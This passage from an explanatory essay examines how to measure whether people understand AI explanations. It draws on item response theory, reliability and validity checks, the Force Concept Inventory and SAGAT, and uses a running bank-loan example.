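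| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by understanding the loan model |
| Systematised concept | Knowing how a change to one input would affect the score |
| Measurement instrument | Twenty questions about such changes, with a marking scheme |
| Measurement | Ben gets 12 out of 20 |

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. If a result then looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the problem is the definition or the questions. Suppose Carla gets full marks but still states the wrong rule. If the bank has written down the definition in the table, it can say that she passes, because the definition doesn't require her to state the rule. Anyone who thinks it should can then challenge the definition, including applicants who know nothing about software.

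Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Broniatowski (2021) argues in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the standards institute NIST, that the field confuses two things. An *explanation* describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an *interpretation* tells people what the output means for their decision. When a warning light comes on in a car, the driver can know the explanation without the interpretation, or the reverse. The explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

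Broniatowski bases this on *fuzzy-trace theory*, which holds that people store information in several forms at once, including a detailed *verbatim* version and a simple *gist*, and prefer to decide using the least precise gist that still makes the distinction they need. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and is right 26.7% of the time. A novice concludes that it is useless. A computer scientist notices that reversing every answer would make it right 73.3% of the time. Both have read the number correctly, so they would get the same mark if they were tested only on repeating it.

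A definition also has to state what people are supposed to understand. In his talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Speith distinguished understanding an explanation from understanding an output or a model. Anna knew that the bank had refused her, so she understood the output, but she misunderstood what the model did with her years in the job.

### Why raw accuracies don't compare

Most behavioural tests report the share of questions people answered correctly. That share depends on how much people understand, but also on how hard the questions were. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the two separately. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) gives the version with three parameters for each question:

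probability of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, which would be their understanding of the AI. The question's difficulty, b, is on the same scale. The slope, a, sets how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability, and c is the probability that someone with very little ability guesses correctly.

Suppose two studies ask people whether a bank will grant a loan, and a is 1 for every question. Because each question has two possible answers, c is .5. By convention, a person of average ability has a θ of 0.

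| Ability (θ) | Difficulty (b) | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .5 + .5 ÷ (1 + 1) | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | .5 + .5 ÷ (1 + 2.72) | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | .5 + .5 ÷ (1 + 1) | 75% |

If the first study used average questions and the second used harder ones, people of average ability would score 75% in the first and 63% in the second, despite having the same understanding. Someone comparing the papers might conclude that the first study had the better explanation. Equal accuracies can mislead too, because people with an ability of 1 would also score 75% on the harder questions. Rescaling the results so that guessing counts as 0 doesn't help, because the scores for people of average ability would still differ, at .50 and .27.

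Even with item response theory, each study's scale has its own zero, which is the average ability of its participants. Researchers can connect the scales by including some of the same questions in each study. Suppose the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the first study's scale and −0.3 on the second's. The questions haven't changed, so the second group's average ability must be 0.5 higher (assuming that ability varies equally in both groups).

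It is harder to write a standard test for explanations than for school subjects. Every physics class teaches the same Newton's laws, but questions about a loan model don't apply to a tumour classifier. Researchers could apply every explanation method to the same few reference models, whose rules they know, and ask the same questions each time. They would then have to check whether the resulting ranking of methods also held for the models that banks and hospitals use.

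Current tests would also need better questions. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) used item response theory to build a test of general knowledge about AI, with guidelines that allow a guessing probability of up to .35. A question with only two possible answers has a guessing probability of .5, so prediction tests would need more answer options. Item response theory also assumes that a person's answers depend only on their ability and not on one another. Several questions about the same explanation can violate this assumption, because someone who misreads the explanation may get all of them wrong.

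A continuous scale may not suit every test either. In the experiment with the camouflaged curves, some people who saw correct heatmaps predicted well while others stayed near chance. A statistical model that sorts people into those who have found the rule and those who haven't might describe these results better.

No one seems to have put a test of people's understanding of explanations on a shared scale in this way. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes related models already in use for AI systems, but in that work the AI takes the test.

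### Reliability and the multitrait-multimethod test

Reliability is the requirement that existing questionnaires come closest to meeting, at least in the sense that their items agree with one another. For prediction tests, the number of questions limits it. Suppose someone would get 75% of all possible questions right but answers only 20 of them. The typical error from chance alone is:

√(.75 × .25 ÷ 20) = .097

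One person's score on a 20-question test will often be 10 percentage points too high or too low. This matters little when researchers average the scores of 50 people. But a bank testing whether one loan officer understands its model would need about 80 questions to halve the error.

To check validity against other measures, psychologists often use the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It requires at least two constructs and two methods, with each method measuring every construct. For explanations, a researcher could give the same people these six measures:

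| Construct | Questionnaire | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rating of the explanation | How often they open the explanation when they don't have to |
| Trust | Rating of the AI | How many points they bet on its answers |
| Understanding | Rating of their own understanding | How well they predict the effect of a change |

Stumpf and colleagues suggest betting as a measure of trust but warn that behaviour can show reliance without trust. A real study would therefore need to check the behavioural measures as well as the ratings.

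The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of measures. In this invented matrix, Q stands for questionnaire and B for behaviour. The correlations in bold are between two measures of the same construct.

| | Satisfaction Q | Trust Q | Understanding Q | Satisfaction B | Trust B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Q | .80 | | | | |
| Understanding Q | .85 | .82 | | | |
| Satisfaction B | **.40** | .31 | .38 | | |
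| Trust B | .30 | **.35** | .28 | .25 | |
| Understanding B | .10 | .12 | **.15** | .10 | .20 |

By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the bold correlations should be large and should exceed the correlations between different constructs, whether the methods are the same or different. Here, people's ratings of their own understanding correlate more strongly with how often they open the explanation (.38) and how much they bet (.28) than with how well they predict (.15). The three ratings also correlate with one another at .80 or more. The researcher would conclude that the questionnaires mostly measure a general impression of the AI.

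Unreliable measures also weaken correlations. But if the two measures of understanding had reliabilities of .9 and .5, they could still correlate at up to .67, so unreliability could not explain a correlation of .15.

Nobody seems to have completed such a matrix for AI explanations, but the experiment with the curves supplies part of one. People's ratings were closely related to one another but only weakly related to how accurate those people were. That resembles the invented matrix, but the experiment had only one behavioural measure, which is too few for the full test.

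### Norms for different readers

A score of 14 out of 20 means little until you know how other people score. If applicants average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and auditors average 16 with a standard deviation of 2, then a score of 14 is 1.3 standard deviations above average for an applicant but 1 below average for an auditor.

Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability applies to everyone, but that researchers may be able to define one for each intended audience if they know how skills and personality traits vary within that audience. He mentions *numeracy* (skill with numbers) and *need for cognition* (how much someone enjoys mental effort). A table of percentages, for example, might suit a numerate loan officer but confuse a less numerate applicant.

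Norms require a sample that represents the audience, including people who misread the display. The CoAX and CoXAM studies excluded such people, and norms set without them would be too high.

*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study that would take such differences into account. Medical students, junior doctors and senior doctors would read eight patient cases and decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. A control group would get no model. The others would see one of two simple models, with either a verbatim explanation or one that gives the gist from a computer scientist's or a doctor's point of view. The study would also measure participants' numeracy and thinking style.

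Their two self-report measures have Cronbach's alphas of .90 and .94, but the researchers acknowledge that such measures cannot show whether someone has misinterpreted a model. They therefore plan to ask participants whether they agree with statements of the gist, and to record participants' decisions. As of June 2025, they had not piloted the study.

The researchers expect people to agree with a model more often when it is interpretable and explainable. They also expect people who understand the gist less well to defer to the model more, even when it is wrong. If both are true, frequent agreement could reflect either good or poor understanding, unless the researchers separately score the cases where the model is wrong.

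### Predicting the score of a new explanation

A bank that changes its letters every month cannot test each version on hundreds of people. It could use item response theory to estimate how features of a letter affect the difficulty of questions about it. Suppose earlier tests suggested this equation:

difficulty = 0.3 × number of inputs + 0.8 if the letter doesn't say whom it compares the applicant with

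A letter like Anna's, with three inputs and no mention of the average applicant, would have a difficulty of 1.7. Mentioning the average applicant would reduce it to 0.9. With four answer options (c = .25) and a slope of 1, the share of average readers who answered correctly should rise from 37% to 47%. If the bank tested the new letter and close to 47% answered correctly, it would have more reason to rely on the equation for the next letter.

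Existing cognitive models make similar predictions, but not yet for letters.

### Showing that the score matters

If people need to understand an AI in order to catch its mistakes, those who score higher on the measure should also catch more of them. This isn't automatic, since in the apartment experiments the people who were best at predicting the model did not correct more of its errors.

To test whether understanding a model helps people catch its mistakes, a bank could measure how well its loan officers understand the model and then have them review old applications, including some the model got wrong. Officers who understand the model may also know more about lending, so the bank should compare officers with similar knowledge of lending. An even better test would give randomly chosen officers a clearer explanation and check whether their understanding and their ability to catch mistakes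 both improve.

Measuring the effect of explanations does not establish whether understanding them helps people catch an AI's mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. However, the harm came from the biased predictions. In the original study, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), accuracy fell by 11.3 points when clinicians saw those predictions without explanations. Neither result shows whether clinicians who understood the explanations caught more mistakes than those who didn't, because both are averages across clinicians.

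### Keeping developers from gaming the score

Once a bank uses a score to choose which explanation to adopt, developers have a reason to raise that score by any means. Researchers already know this problem from computational scores, but tests on people can have it too. If the questions are public, a developer can write a letter that answers only those questions.

Suppose people who read the old letter get 60% of the public questions right and 55% of new ones, while people who read a letter tuned to the public questions get 90% and 60%. Only 5 points of the 30-point gain carried over to questions the developer hadn't seen. The bank could guard against this by drawing new questions for each test from a large secret collection. Item response theory makes that practical because it can put people's scores on the same scale even when they answer different questions.

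Wallach and colleagues treat the consequences of using a measure as evidence about its validity. If a test leads banks to write letters that make the test easy to pass but are useless to applicants, that counts against the test, even if it worked well before anyone knew about it.

### How physics teachers measured understanding

Physics teaching shows what it can take to build a test of understanding. Many students can recite Newton's laws and solve textbook problems but still believe a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes spent three years in the 1980s trying versions of a test on more than 1,000 students. They first asked for written answers, then used the most common misconceptions as the wrong options in a multiple-choice version. Their test led to the *Force Concept Inventory*, which Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in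 1992.

A test for explanations could use the same method. The bank could ask applicants to explain their letters in their own words, then turn their mistakes into answer options. One question might be, "If you stay in your job for another year, what will happen to your score?" The options could be "It will fall by a point," "It will rise by a point," "It will stay the same," and "I can't tell from the letter." An applicant who made Anna's mistake would choose the first option. The last would be correct for an applicant who had read only the attribution.

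In 1998, Richard Hake compared results on the inventory and a closely related test from 62 courses with about 6,500 students. Students who already know a lot have less room to improve, so he used the *normalised gain*:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

A class that improves from 40% to 70% has a normalised gain of .5, because it gained 30 of a possible 60 points. A class that improves from 80% to 90% has the same gain. Traditional courses averaged .23, while courses in which students discussed and worked on problems in class averaged .48. The teachers sent in their own results, so some unsuccessful courses may be missing. Even so, the comparison gave teachers a common measure of how much students learned in different courses.

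Critics found problems that became visible only because so many people used the test. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller showed in 1995 that students' answers did not group by the six concepts the test was supposed to cover. Hestenes and Halloun replied that answers would not group this way for students who had not yet formed a coherent idea of force. In 2018, Adrienne Traxler and colleagues found that several questions were unfair to women, and that removing all the unfair questions roughly halved the gap between men and women in their main sample. Later studies found that classes with higher starting scores tend to have higher normalised gains, so normalised gain doesn't fully remove the advantage of knowing more beforehand.

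Other researchers have since reanalysed the test with item response theory. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) estimated properties of each question, such as its difficulty, that are meant not to depend on which students took the test. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) allowed for more than one underlying ability. The test could therefore be useful before its designers had settled every question about the construct.

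### Pausing the task to ask questions

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures whether people understand what is happening while they work. The engineer Mica Endsley developed it for military pilots in the 1980s. Researchers stop a simulated flight at random moments, blank the displays, and ask the pilot questions about the situation. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

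Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. According to Stumpf and colleagues, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have applied these three levels to explanations. They recommend SAGAT for testing whether explanations have improved people's mental models. If the AI that ranks patients for an intensive care bed paused in the middle of a simulated shift, a nurse might have to answer:

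| Level | Question | How researchers check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which patient did the AI rank first? | Look at its ranking |
| Comprehension | Which difference between the top two patients decided their order? | Analyse the model |
| Projection | What would the ranking be if the second patient's oxygen level fell? | Change the input and run the model again |

The comprehension question is the hardest to mark, because researchers need a correct explanation before they can tell whether the nurse's answer is right.

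To write the questions, researchers have to find out what people in a particular job need to know. They use *goal-directed task analysis*, which breaks a job into its goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. They have to repeat this for every new job, so a pilot's score and a nurse's score are not on the same scale.

Critics of SAGAT object that the pauses interrupt the task and may make people pay attention to whatever they expect questions about. Endsley reported that the pauses did not measurably change pilots' performance and that pilots could still answer several minutes after a pause began. Critics also object that SAGAT depends on memory, since a nurse who knows where to find a patient's oxygen level doesn't have to remember it. Francis Durso and colleagues therefore developed an alternative that leaves the displays visible and measures how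 quickly people answer.

### Four views on how to proceed

Longo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was still unclear how to evaluate explanation methods. Researchers still disagree about what to do first.

Yang and colleagues want a general theory of how people interpret explanations. Without one, they argue, researchers have to validate each explanation separately and can't build up general knowledge. But testing such a theory requires a trustworthy measure of understanding, which researchers lack. Supporters of theory can answer that researchers can improve the theory and the measure together, as Cronbach and Meehl expected psychologists to do with theories and tests. If a prediction fails, either the theory or the test may be wrong, and further experiments can help show which.

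Stumpf and colleagues put more weight on standard instruments and experiments that others can reuse. At their seminar, Nava Tintarev pointed out that researchers have rarely tried to replicate studies of explanations, which would be easier with shared tests. But everyone might adopt a bad test. If the field had chosen a satisfaction scale as its standard measure of understanding, it would now have many comparable results about the wrong thing. Wide use partly addresses this risk because it produces the data needed to find a test's faults. Critics could find those of the Force Concept Inventory only after thousands of students had answered the same questions. Researchers who each write their own questionnaire never collect enough data to do this.

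Others would rather test every application separately. A bank mainly needs to know whether its own applicants understand its own letters, and a standard test might miss what is unusual about them. But separate tests are expensive, their results may not apply once the bank retrains its model, and other banks learn little from them. Local tests would still be necessary even with a standard one. Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers check validity again whenever they use a measure in a new context. If each local test included a few shared questions, it could serve the bank and help other researchers compare results.

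Afroogh and colleagues make the most radical proposal. They want to stop using after-the-fact explanations of complex models to win users' trust, and instead have experts in each field check the AI's outputs and certify its performance, much as regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They don't object to models that are interpretable by design or to tools that help developers find faults.

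Part of their case is a logical argument about using a simple model to explain a complex one. If the simple model matches the complex one completely, the complex model is interpretable too and needs no separate explanation. If it doesn't, one needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end. The second half of this argument is weak. Ben's rule of thumb is a poor match for the bank's formula, but researchers don't need another explanation to measure how far its debt limit departs from the real one for any group of applicants.

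Their practical argument is stronger. They reject having experts check explanations, because an expert who endorses an inaccurate explanation only makes it more convincing. They would instead have experts check the AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

Experts cannot check all the outcomes of loan decisions, however, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, as Stumpf and colleagues note. Certification also wouldn't tell Anna what to change before she applies again. Using an interpretable model for such decisions, as Afroogh and colleagues could recommend, would not remove the need to measure what applicants understand. Anna's bank already uses one, and she could still misread an accurate account of its simple formula.
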